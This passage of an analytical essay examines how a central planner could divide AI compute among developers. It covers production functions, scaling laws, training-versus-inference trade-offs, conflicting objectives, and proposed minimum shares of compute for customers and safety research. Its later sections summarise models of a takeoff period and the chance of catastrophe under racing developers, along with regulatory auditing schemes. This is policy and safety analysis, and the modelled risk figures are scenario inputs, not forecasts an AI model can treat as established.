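Faster linear solvers speed up each step but do not remove this growth. Even the speedup per step is smaller than one might expect, according to Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026) in *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP*, because successive problems in branch-and-bound differ only slightly, so the simplex method can restart from the previous solution and finish in a few iterations. Blin and colleagues instead solve many of these related problems at once on a GPU, and suggest that making good use of GPUs may require rethinking branch-and-bound.

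Çördük, Sielski and colleagues (2025), in *GPU-Accelerated Primal Heuristics for Mixed Integer Programming*, used GPUs to search for good plans without proving them optimal. They found workable plans for 221 problems in a standard benchmark, but the objective gap was 22%, so many of the plans were probably well short of the best. Yes-or-no variables are also necessary when a project's later units of compute yield more than its first ones. *B³-PWL* (2026) presents a GPU method for such curved relationships and describes the use of GPUs in exact branch-and-bound as still limited.

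Dividing compute is probably a manageable calculation as long as the plan stays coarse. There are about 10⁷⁰ ways to assign each of 100 sites to one of five developers, too many to check, but a planner doesn't need to prove that a plan is the best. The linear version gives a ceiling on the score any plan could reach. In the example, a planner who had found the 98-point plan would know that no other plan could add more than 8 points. A shortfall of that size may well be smaller than the errors in the estimated yields.

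### A simulated planner against simulated markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, published by Ricardo Alonzo Fernández Salguero in June 2026, compared a computerized planner with markets in artificial economies, each with 150 sectors and 140 firms. A scoring program combined eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality, poor quality and pollution, into a single loss score. Over ten economies, the planner's mean loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for a market with smoother prices and extra reserve supply. The planner also did better in five further economies, and a search for conditions under which it would do worse found none.

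Fernández Salguero cautions against reading this as evidence that planning works better, mainly because the simulation gives the planner the true production table. The firms never use that table, and don't even have to buy inputs from each other. The planner also receives every sector's capacity, and its demand estimates are off by only about 3%.

The market has other handicaps. The program assigns firms to sectors at random, and in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors, or 40.7%, have no firm at all. No firm can enter them later, however high the price. The planner's rules favour essential goods, which the scoring rewards, and the markets have no such rule. Rights violations count towards the loss, but the program fixes the planner's at zero. Four of the five types of economy in the further test had already appeared in the main one, so winning there is little evidence of how the planner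 would cope with unfamiliar conditions.

The benchmark is more informative about calculation. In a separate test with 2,600 sectors, the computer ran 90 rounds of the Leontief calculation in less than a hundredth of a second. Fernández Salguero concludes that collecting and updating data and dealing with people who respond strategically would be much harder than the arithmetic. A compute planner would have to get its production table from the developers, so Hayek's objection about dispersed knowledge would still apply.

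## Do AI projects use their inputs in fixed proportions?

A compute planner's production table would list the chip-hours, training text and researchers' time that each project needs. If a project must use these in fixed proportions, taking away half its chips halves its results, however much it has of everything else. But if the developer can make up for the missing chips with better data or more researchers, a planner who assumes fixed proportions will overestimate the loss and may send chips to the wrong project. Economists describe both cases with production functions, formulas that give the output from any combination of inputs.

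### Three production functions

Suppose 100 units of compute (K) and 100 units of researchers' time (L) give a project 100 units of results (Y). With fixed proportions, as in Leontief's model, the scarcer input determines the output:

Y = min(K, L)

If half the researchers leave, output falls to 50 and extra compute is useless. The Cobb-Douglas function, which Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas fitted to American manufacturing data in 1928, allows much easier substitution. With equal weights it is

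Y = K^½ × L^½

Here the project can make up for losing half its researchers by doubling its compute. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function contains both of these as special cases:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a project that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by about σ%. As σ approaches 0 the function approaches fixed proportions, and as σ approaches 1 it approaches Cobb-Douglas. Economists call two inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The table shows how much compute the project needs to keep its output at 100 as researchers leave:

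| Researchers' time | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | σ = 0.75 | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | Impossible | 247 | 200 | 167 |
| 25 | Impossible | 1,424 | 400 | 225 |
| 12.5 | Impossible | Impossible | 800 | 271 |
| 0 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | 400 |

A linear program can approximate such a curve if the planner enters several recipes for the same project. Suppose the planner knows two recipes from the σ = 0.75 column, one with 100 units of each input and one with 247 of compute and 50 of researchers' time. With 75 units of researchers' time, the program would assign half the work to each recipe and use 173 units of compute, although the true curve requires only 137. More recipes would shrink this error, but estimating the curve itself is harder.

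### Compute and data

For language models, researchers have measured part of the curve. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly it guesses the next token (a word or piece of a word):

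loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could avoid. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer can use extra compute for a larger model, more tokens or both.

The team's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.9367, the sum of a constant (1.69), a size term (0.0835) and a data term (0.1632). Halving the number of tokens raises the data term by about 0.035, so the size term has to fall by the same amount to keep the loss unchanged, which takes a model 4.9 times as large. Each token then requires 4.9 times as much compute, but there are half as many tokens, so the total is about 2.5 times the original.

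With a quarter of the text, a model would have to be 2,200 times as large to match the original loss, and training it would take about 550 times the original compute. With an eighth, the part of the loss due to limited data rises by more than the entire part due to limited model size, so even an infinitely large model could not match the original loss.

These figures depend heavily on the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the constants fitted them poorly. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and the fitting program had stopped too early. The same calculation with three versions of the constants gives the following multiples of the original compute:

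| Constants | Half the text | A quarter | An eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed in 2022 | 2.5 | 550 | Impossible |
| Before rounding | 1.9 | 33 | Impossible |
| Corrected fit | 1.2 | 3.7 | Impossible |

Rounding alone accounts for the difference between 33 and 550. A planner who used the printed constants would conclude that compute can barely replace text after the first halving, when the corrected constants imply that the second halving requires fairly little extra compute.

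Even the corrected figures are least reliable where a planner would most need them. The 2022 formula adds its terms for model size and amount of text, as if the benefit of a larger model did not depend on how much text there is. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the two interact and that the additive formula errs most when a model is very large or very small for its data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found in experiments with limited text that the penalty for scarce text grows with model size. A larger model is therefore a poorer replacement for missing text than the 2022 formula implies.

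A rule of thumb from the same work looks more like one of Leontief's coefficients. For a given amount of training compute, a developer gets the lowest loss with about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original guidance. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss with a fixed amount of training compute. The earlier models GPT-3 and Gopher used one or two tokens per parameter, and developers who want a small model that is cheap to run now use as many as 2,000. At the scale of frontier training runs, the additive formula and Videau and colleagues' version give best ratios that differ by a factor of 100.

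Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, nonetheless assume fixed proportions. In their "Leontief scaling law", a model's quality is the smaller of two terms, one for its size and one for its data. They calculate that σ between size and data is about 0.76 under the 2022 law, and regard fixed proportions as a reasonable simplification. But 0.76 is closer to Cobb-Douglas than to Leontief, and the assumption affects their conclusions. In their model, a developer that has run out of new text has no use for a larger model, so cheaper chips only reduce its training bill. Recent experiments suggest that such a developer could benefit considerably from the extra compute that cheaper chips would let it buy.

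### Making the same text go further

The 2022 law describes models trained on each piece of text once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that in a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as training on new text, though further passes soon added little. Four passes over a quarter of the text take the same compute as one pass over all of it, so if the study's result holds at Chinchilla's scale, a developer with a quarter of the text would need hardly any extra compute to train an equally good model.

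The number of useful passes over the same data also depends on the training method. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) raised it from 8 to 32 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Half the gain came from updating the model after smaller batches of text, and the other half came from changes such as recombining the documents before each pass.

With unlimited compute, developers can get even more out of a limited supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens. Repeating the text eventually made the models worse, because they memorised it. The researchers therefore used a penalty against memorising that was up to 30 times stronger than usual, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match their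 best result. Running several models at once takes more compute, but a single small model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit.

Compute can also produce new text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rephrase each document 32 times, which helped as much as having 1.48 times as much original text. Gains from plain rephrasing levelled off at 32 versions. Splitting each document and inserting generated explanations between its parts raised the figure to 1.80.

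Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include the compute used for rewriting text in the compute budget. Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter of the new model, and rewriting one takes about four per parameter of the rewriting model. If the two models are the same size and 32% of the training text consists of rewrites, rewriting adds about 21% to the training compute. With their 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter and a new model of 22 billion parameters, it adds less than 2%.

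The 22-billion-parameter model also predicted text better than the model that rewrote its training text on 10 of 16 collections, although its training took a tenth as much compute. In a separate test with limited text, models of up to 3 billion parameters did better with rewrites made by a model of their own size than with the best use of the original text alone. The gains therefore do not come only from copying a stronger model.

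The best share of rewritten text varies, so a planner could not enter one fixed figure in a table. Roberts and colleagues estimate that it rises with the compute budget, from under 10% to 32% for general text, and reaches 100% for mathematics and code. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta study of more than 1,000 models, found that about 30% was best. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than those trained on natural text, but rephrased text alone gave no speedup. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) scored models on benchmark tasks and found that 60–80% worked best.

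All these models are small by frontier standards, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones. But the pressure to substitute compute for text is strong. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that compute for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training on text, grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3%. A linear program could treat rewriting as a separate project that turns compute into text. The shadow price of compute would then rise when text was scarce.

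### Training and inference

A developer can improve a model's answers by training it longer or by using more compute for each answer, such as by letting the model reason at length or picking the best of many attempts. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from a rule of thumb that using ten times as much of one allows a developer to use about a tenth as much of the other. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. It can switch to 10 units of each with no loss of quality, which reduces the total from 101 to 20. Switching again, to 100 units for training and 1 for inference, would bring the total back to 101, so an equal division uses the least compute.

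More generally, let a change of β factors of ten in training compute T offset a change of α factors of ten in inference compute I. Quality then stays the same at every point

(10^(−βt) × T, 10^(αt) × I)

for any number t. The total T + I is lowest where αI = βT, so training should get a share of α/(α + β) and inference the rest. If ten times the training compute saved 99% of the inference compute, α would be 2 and β would be 1, and training should get two-thirds.

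This is the Cobb-Douglas function again, because T^α × I^β keeps the same value along that path. The elasticity of substitution between the two uses is 1, and their best shares don't depend on how much compute the developer has. OpenAI's 2025 split, roughly half for inference and half for research and training, is consistent with the rule but only weak evidence for it. The research and training half includes experiments as well as final training runs, while Epoch AI's argument covers only the training of the model that customers use.

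How much training compute a developer can replace with inference compute depends on the task. When answers are easy to check, as with software that has automatic tests, repeated attempts can reduce training compute by up to three orders of magnitude while increasing inference compute by up to six. When answers are hard to check, the limits are about 1 and 1.45 orders of magnitude. Within these limits, a developer could make up for a smaller training run by using more compute per answer, so a planner who capped training runs to slow the growth of capabilities would have to monitor inference too.

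The compute an AI system needs per solved task depends on how the developer organises the work, which a central planner would find hard to observe from outside. In *The Organization of Inference*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave AI agents 40 software-repair tasks and doubled the amount of text they could process on each one. Agents that started work immediately solved 59.6% of their attempts with either allowance, because they rarely needed the extra. Agents that first had to write a plan without seeing the problem improved from 36.2% to 51.2%. In a separate trial with the larger allowance, agents that saw the problem before planning solved 82.5%, about 30 points more than those that didn't plan.

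### Compute and researchers

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for research compute and researchers. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they measured how much compute per researcher rose as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They estimated σ at about 2.6 in their first specification, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes, but close to zero in their second, which means nearly fixed proportions.

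The specifications differ in what they count as the input. The first counts research compute. The second counts the experiments that this compute could pay for at the scale of the largest current models, on the theory that small experiments may not reveal what works in large ones. An invented example shows how this can reverse the answer:

| Change over the period | Counting compute | Counting frontier-scale experiments |
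|---|---|---|
| Input per researcher | × 100 | × 0.1 |
| Researcher's pay relative to the price of the input | × 10 | × 0.01 |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

The columns differ only in that a frontier-scale experiment now needs 1,000 times as much compute. In the first column, the relative price changes tenfold and the input changes a hundredfold, so σ is 2. In the second, the relative price changes a hundredfold and the input changes only tenfold, so σ is 0.5.

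The disagreement is thus mainly about how much researchers can learn from small experiments, and the companies' spending does not show this. Data on four companies over about a decade would be weak evidence in any case, and the method assumes that each company chose the cheapest mix of compute and researchers.

Which estimate is closer matters a great deal to a planner. Suppose the project in the first table keeps its 100 units of compute but gets ten times as many researchers. Its output would rise from 100 to 433 if σ were 2 and to 255 if σ were 0.75, but would stay at 100 with fixed proportions. If σ is close to zero, a planner who divides the chips also largely decides how fast each developer's research advances. If σ is high, developers can escape much of that control by adding researchers. AI systems that do research would make this easier, although they would need inference compute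 themselves.

### How quickly the recipes go out of date

So far the possibilities have stayed the same while developers chose among them, but new algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result. Hao and Merrill use trend estimates that Epoch AI had posted by May 2026. Better algorithms cut the compute needed to about a third each year, and a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computation as it did the year before. A plan that kept its original coefficients would overstate requirements by these factors:

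| Age of the coefficients | Compute needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 3 | 4.1 |
| 5 years | 243 | About 1,170 |

By the end of a five-year plan, a project allotted 1,000 chip-hours would need only about four to get the result the planner intended. In Carter's test, by contrast, American input proportions from 1939 still gave a total within 3% of the actual one 22 years later. A quarterly plan like the one for wartime metals would keep the error to about a third, or less if the planner adjusted for the trend.

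Developers mostly use better algorithms to train better models rather than to save chips, and the compute used in training grows about fivefold a year by the same estimates. A planner who kept the coefficients fixed would therefore also be planning for results that nobody wanted any more.

Correcting every project by the same factor of three would introduce new errors, because algorithms improve more for some purposes than for others. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model in which an imaginary planner divides investment between AI and other uses, combines chips and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute. According to its documentation, this reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension, misses differences between small and large scales, and leaves out data.

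Rationing compute might speed up changes in the proportions of inputs that developers use. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese developers have adapted to American restrictions on chips, and credits DeepSeek's cheap, competitive models to better memory management and synthetic data. If so, a developer's old input coefficients would no longer apply after a planner cut its allotment. But the example does not show that scarcity caused the improvements, or that they fully replaced the missing chips. Developers with plenty of compute also gain from more efficient methods, and DeepSeek might have done better with more chips.

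### Where proportions are nearly fixed

Inputs are much harder to replace once a training run has begun. Each accelerator has a fixed amount of memory, and the model has to fit in the combined memory of the accelerators training it. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for every parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.1 terabytes. Training it therefore takes at least 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, however long the developer is willing to wait. Training also needs memory for intermediate results, which developers can reduce by recalculating some results instead of storing them, but this takes extra compute. Some rules for sharing a computer cluster are based on the stronger assumption that every job needs processors and memory in a fixed ratio.

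Network links limit how far adding chips can shorten training. Running 10,000 chips for one hour may accomplish less than running 1,000 chips for ten hours, because the larger group has to exchange more data and may spend much of its time waiting. A planner who counts only chip-hours would treat the two as equal. In an extreme example from Min, a model with 70 billion parameters trains repeatedly on 10 trillion tokens until it stops improving. This would need only 6,144 H100s but take 22.6 years, because the 340 million updates have to run one after another. In a simulation for a model of this size, splitting it across eight times as many chips made training 3.75 times as fast, which would still leave about six years, and splitting it further brought no more speed.

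Larger batches shorten training by reducing the number of updates, but they can make the model worse. In Min's tests of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64 GPUs with a large batch did best when time was short. When the time limit was four times as long, 16 GPUs with a small batch did better than 64 with a large one. A planner who assumed that more chips always help would have given too many to a project with the longer limit.

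Software can tie a developer to one make of chip. Programs tuned for Nvidia's GPUs may run slowly or not at all on Google's TPUs until engineers adapt them, so TPUs are a poor short-term replacement for GPUs that a planner takes away. Over a year or two, a developer could adapt its programs to run on both. Anthropic already rents most of its compute from Amazon and Google, which both design their own accelerators.

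## What should a compute plan maximise, and is compute wasted when it is split?

No algorithm can choose a plan until someone has supplied an objective, and Kantorovich mostly avoided choosing one. In the plywood problem, the engineers had already fixed the proportions of the five woods. In his later book on the whole economy, he again assumed a "given assortment" of goods. If planners have settled on three nappies for every towel, they only need to make as many sets in that ratio as possible. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, Shalizi objects that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the ratio.

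A small example shows how much the ratio decides. Two developers have 50 units of compute each. With one unit, the first can produce either one unit of customer service or one of safety research. The second is better at serving customers, and can produce either two units of service or one of safety research. The planner fixes the ratio of service to safety research and makes as much of both as possible:

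| Ratio of service to safety | Service | Safety research | Service lost per extra unit of safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 112.5 | 37.5 | 1 |
| 1 to 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 2 |

A planner who asks for equal amounts of safety research and customer service implicitly judges that the last unit of safety research is worth two units of customer service, without anyone having to defend that judgment or even notice it.

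A private firm can compare nappies with towels by the profit each brings, but a planner who sets the prices can't, because changing the prices would change which plan looked best. More generally, Koopmans (1975) observed in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* that economics is often defined as the study of the "best use of scarce resources", and that every noun and adjective in that phrase needs defining for the case at hand.

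A compute planner's task is easier than Gosplan's in one respect, because there are far fewer options to rank. Shalizi argues that nobody could form real preferences over 12 million products. A legislature could, however, debate the relative importance of four or five uses of compute, though disagreements would remain. Shalizi also warns that when citizens vote on a summary of a plan, officials fill in the details according to their own values. For example, voters might reserve a quarter of all compute for safety research but leave officials to decide which experiments qualify.

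### Five objectives that conflict

| Objective | Possible measure | Use of compute it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales of AI services | Inference for the customers who pay most |
| Capability | The best model's performance | One very large training run |
| Scientific output | Useful discoveries | Inference for researchers, including those who cannot pay |
| National advantage | Lead over a rival country | Domestic developers, and keeping chips from rivals |
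| Safety | Chance of avoiding a catastrophe | Safety research and slower capability research |

Revenue is the easiest of these to measure, but a planner has to choose the period over which to count it. Frontier training runs cost around $500 million in compute by early 2026, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation, with uncertain returns. A planner who maximised this year's sales would cancel most of those runs and use the chips to serve customers. *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, avoids this by maximising the present value of all future consumption. However, it models a single representative household, so it leaves out how the gains are divided among people.

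Capability sounds like one quantity, but different measures give very different values to extra compute. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate from the 2022 scaling law that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. If a task consists of many steps that must all succeed, halving the error per step roughly doubles the length of task that the model can complete half the time. Starting from an error of 10% per step, the figures are:

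| Training compute | Error per step | Steps completed with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.6 |
| 90 | 5% | 13.5 |
| 8,100 | 2.5% | 27.4 |

The first 90-fold increase removes five percentage points of error and the next removes only 2.5, but the second brings the larger gain in task length. An engineer who checks a model's work every few hours cares mainly about the error rate, while one who wants to hand over whole projects cares about task length.

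This choice also affects whether developers with little compute can catch up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that diminishing returns would eventually leave the biggest spenders with little advantage. All three also worked on the 2026 paper, which narrows the claim. On a measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct test answers, developers with fixed budgets eventually approach the leaders as chips and algorithms improve. On a measure like task length, the leaders can stay ahead as long as they keep increasing their spending.

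According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), research results will increasingly depend on how much computation a researcher can pay for. Equally able researchers with unequal budgets will produce unequal bodies of work, and hiring committees will credit the difference to the researchers themselves. A planner who sought scientific discoveries by giving compute to the scientists with the best recent results would therefore partly reward those who already had the most compute.

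National advantage is relative, so keeping a chip from a rival can help a country as much as using one at home. Anthropic supports tighter American export controls for this reason, hoping that democracies will set the rules for AI by 2028. It also competes with the Chinese developers the controls would restrict. Fogelson and colleagues' distinction applies here too, because where a capability has a ceiling, export controls only delay a rival whose chips and algorithms keep improving. A delay may still be enough for a government's purposes.

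### Dividing 100 units

Suppose the planner has to divide 100 units of compute between two developers. It gives the first developer's results a weight of 3 and the second's a weight of 2. With constant returns, the first developer would get all 100 units, like the favoured project in the earlier linear program.

Now suppose each developer's results grow with the square root of its compute, so that four times the compute brings twice the results. If the first developer gets x units, the planner maximises

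3√x + 2√(100 − x)

The best division makes the last unit equally valuable to both developers. This happens when x/(100 − x) = (3/2)² = 2.25, which gives the first developer 69 units and the second 31. The total is 36.1, compared with 30 if the first developer gets everything. With an exponent of 1.2 instead of 0.5, doubling a developer's compute more than doubles its results, and the ranking reverses:

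| Division | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 30.0 | 300 | 754 |
| 69 and 31 | 36.1 | 269 | 607 |
| 50 and 50 | 35.4 | 250 | 547 |
| 0 and 100 | 20.0 | 200 | 502 |

Diminishing returns also reduce the loss from mistakes. With square-root returns, a planner who swapped the two weights would give the first developer 31 units and the second 69, and lose about 8% of the best possible total. With an exponent of 1.2, the same mistake would give everything to the wrong developer and lose a third of the best possible total.

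The planner therefore needs to know the exponent fairly well. For any exponent a below 1, the ratio of the two shares is 1.5^(1/(1 − a)). An exponent of 0.9 gives a 98-to-2 split, even though returns still diminish. The task lengths in the table above imply an exponent of about 0.15, which gives a 62-to-38 split.

All these totals add the two developers' results together. If the planner cares only about the best model in existence, a second, weaker model adds nothing, and one developer should get all the compute however steeply returns diminish. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives this case some support, since it attributes advances at the frontier mainly to more training compute, with only modest contributions from shared algorithms or any one developer's techniques. Technical progress matters more below the frontier, where it lets developers fit existing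 capabilities into smaller and cheaper models. A planner who wanted cheap, widely available AI would have less reason to concentrate compute.

Letting a market divide the compute doesn't remove the difficulty. Shalizi notes that increasing returns also undermine the standard proofs that markets are efficient, and that industries with increasing returns tend towards monopoly.

### Train once, deploy many

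Epoch AI gives a reason to expect increasing returns when a developer both trains and runs its models. Training is a one-off cost, after which the developer can run as many copies of the model as its chips allow. The argument combines two assumptions. With a given model, doubling the inference compute I doubles the output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. The other assumption is the trade-off from the previous section, with ten times the training compute T saving a factor of 10^c in inference compute. Together they imply that

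output is proportional to I × T^c

The earlier rule of thumb corresponds to a c of 1, though the true value is uncertain. At that value, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples the output. If c is 1 and every developer divides its compute equally between training and inference, 100 units produce:

| Arrangement | Training | Inference | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
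| Two developers with separate models | 25 each | 25 each | 1,250 |
| Five developers with separate models | 10 each | 10 each | 500 |
| Two developers sharing one model | 50 in total | 25 each | 2,500 |

The last row shows that the waste comes from training two weaker models instead of one stronger one. Splitting the inference compute wastes nothing, as long as both developers can run the same model.

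Epoch AI acknowledges that the argument has limits. For any given task, a model probably stops improving after some amount of training, and from then on doubling the compute only doubles the output. The calculation also assumes stable prices, although a large increase in AI services would probably lower their prices. The table therefore exaggerates the waste for tasks that smaller models already do well.

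Trained weights, like data, differ from the steel that Gosplan rationed because every developer can have a complete copy. Running the copies takes chips, but an extra copy leaves nobody else with less, so a planner saves nothing by withholding a model from a developer.

There may still be good reasons to withhold a trained model. A developer that spent $500 million on a training run may not pay for another if its rivals receive the model free, so the planner would have to fund training itself or let the developer charge for access. Sharing dangerous models widely could also help criminals or hostile governments. A plan that treated model weights as a scarce material would not address either problem.

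### Duplicate training runs and independent bets

Shared weights would avoid duplicated training runs, but developers who all built on one model would share its mistakes. Suppose a new training method has a 60% chance of working if one developer puts all the available compute into it. With half the compute each, two developers trying different methods might each have a 40% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.6² = 64%, slightly better than the single large attempt. If both use the same method and it works for both or neither, the second attempt adds nothing and the chance stays at 40%. A planner would therefore have to judge how much the developers' approaches differ, and developers have commercial reasons to keep their approaches secret.

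*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, compares a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with several competing ones. Forethought expected a speedup from pooling compute but thought that bureaucracy and less innovation might cancel it. It found the overall case "very unclear", but its best guess was that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one organisation.

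Forethought also considered a compromise in which one project trains the models and many companies adapt them and compete to sell access. This would keep most of the savings from training once and some of the benefits of competition. But the project could later abandon the arrangement, whereas private companies have to sell good products to survive.

Besides duplicating training, competition can make AI development more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer gains from arriving first but bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. In the model, racing developers get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set to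 maximise the developers' joint payoff, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1%.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the developers would race at that speed. The model therefore can't establish how fast real developers race. Given those inputs, it estimates how much developers would slow down if they stopped competing.

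Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if each published all its capability findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, so none would gain by rushing. Immediate publication would also remove much of the duplicated research. In practice, developers publish late and keep some results private, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

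In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that the US government set minimum shares for how each frontier developer uses its compute. It suggests at least 70% for serving outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The proposal resembles Kantorovich's given assortment, except that it fixes the proportions of an input instead of the outputs. A planner would not have to state how much safety research is worth, but would still be making that judgment by choosing 25% over 10%.

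The shares are one of four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which developers would use all their compute to serve customers. Another would let developers use an AI model for their own research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. In the group's preferred system, once regulators are ready for it, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it.

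A developer could get around the customer share by having an outside company use its models to generate training data and then buying that data. The proposal would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. Auditors with access similar to an employee's would check how the developer uses its compute.

Safety research is harder to audit, since much of it also makes models more capable and the company knows far more about it than the regulator does. The proposal therefore uses publication as the check. A company that did capability research within the 25% would pay the full cost and have to share the results with every competitor. Auditors would mainly confirm that the company had published its code and results.

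Publication could also make the research less useful. Developers might keep their newest models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and so learn little about the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would start with a 5% minimum, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capability research. It would let developers keep some secrets, such as details of a model's architecture, and raise the minimum to around 25% once the rules worked.

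To project the effects, the group assumed that the minimums begin when AI fully automates software engineering. It also assumed that published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which brings the effective research share to 10%. In Gan's model, cutting the research share from 50% to 10% lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 28. The delay is fairly short because research speed depends on the square root of research compute and each developer's total compute doubles every six months.

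About nine of the ten extra months also come early, in the first half of the capability scale. The second half, which accounts for three-quarters of the danger at full speed, takes 3.7 months instead of 2.9. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this weakness in its proposal, writing that constant shares gain most of their time at relatively low capability levels, "the opposite of what we want". Its limit on the age of models used for research would do more to slow the later stages.

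The group developed the proposals in less than a week and calls them tentative. It estimates that Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up if American ones stopped, so a purely domestic rule could gain at most about a year. Its members disagree about whether to begin strong restrictions now, but all favour a moderate trial.

Fixed shares do have a practical advantage over case-by-case risk assessment. They apply equally to every developer, and auditors can check them against records, so a government would find it harder to use them to punish a company it disliked.

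Much of this proposal's effect comes from the customer share. In Gan's model of racing developers, requiring each to use 25% of its compute for safety research, without limiting capability research, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no minimum for safety research and no limit on speed.

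The Institute for Progress's alternative would shift compute only once automated research crossed a danger threshold. It might win wider support, because people who expect no dangerous acceleration would expect it never to apply. But everyone would still have to agree on the threshold.

### Who should give up compute for safety?

More compute for safety research has to come from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources for a single developer over the same takeoff period. The developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator wants to lower the chance of catastrophe as far as possible while limiting how much service customers lose. In the main case, customers can lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have received during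 the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

Taking the compute from capability research slows progress, whereas taking it from customers doesn't change when each new capability arrives. Slower progress gives safety researchers longer to learn before each more dangerous model arrives, but the developer also runs each model for longer, which carries its own risk. On balance, in the main case, taking a unit of compute from capability research reduces the danger 25% more than taking it from customers.

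Slowing research also costs customers something, because better models reach them later. How much it costs depends on what happens to the research chips once the takeoff period ends and the developer no longer needs them for capability research. If customers can use all of these chips immediately, their share jumps to 95%, and every month of delay postpones a large gain. If customers can't use any of them, their share stays at 45% and delay costs much less. Gan measures danger as the risk added up over the whole period, and services on an index:

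| Per unit of compute share moved to safety | Danger removed | Service lost | Danger removed per unit of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| From customers | 3.29 | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| From research, if customers can use the freed chips | 4.10 | 66.1 | 0.062 |
| From research, if they cannot | 4.10 | 37.1 | 0.111 |

Taking compute for safety from customers is as good as taking it from capability research when customers would receive 63.5% of the compute after the takeoff period. The compute for safety should come from customers if their share would be higher than this, and partly from capability research too if it would be lower.

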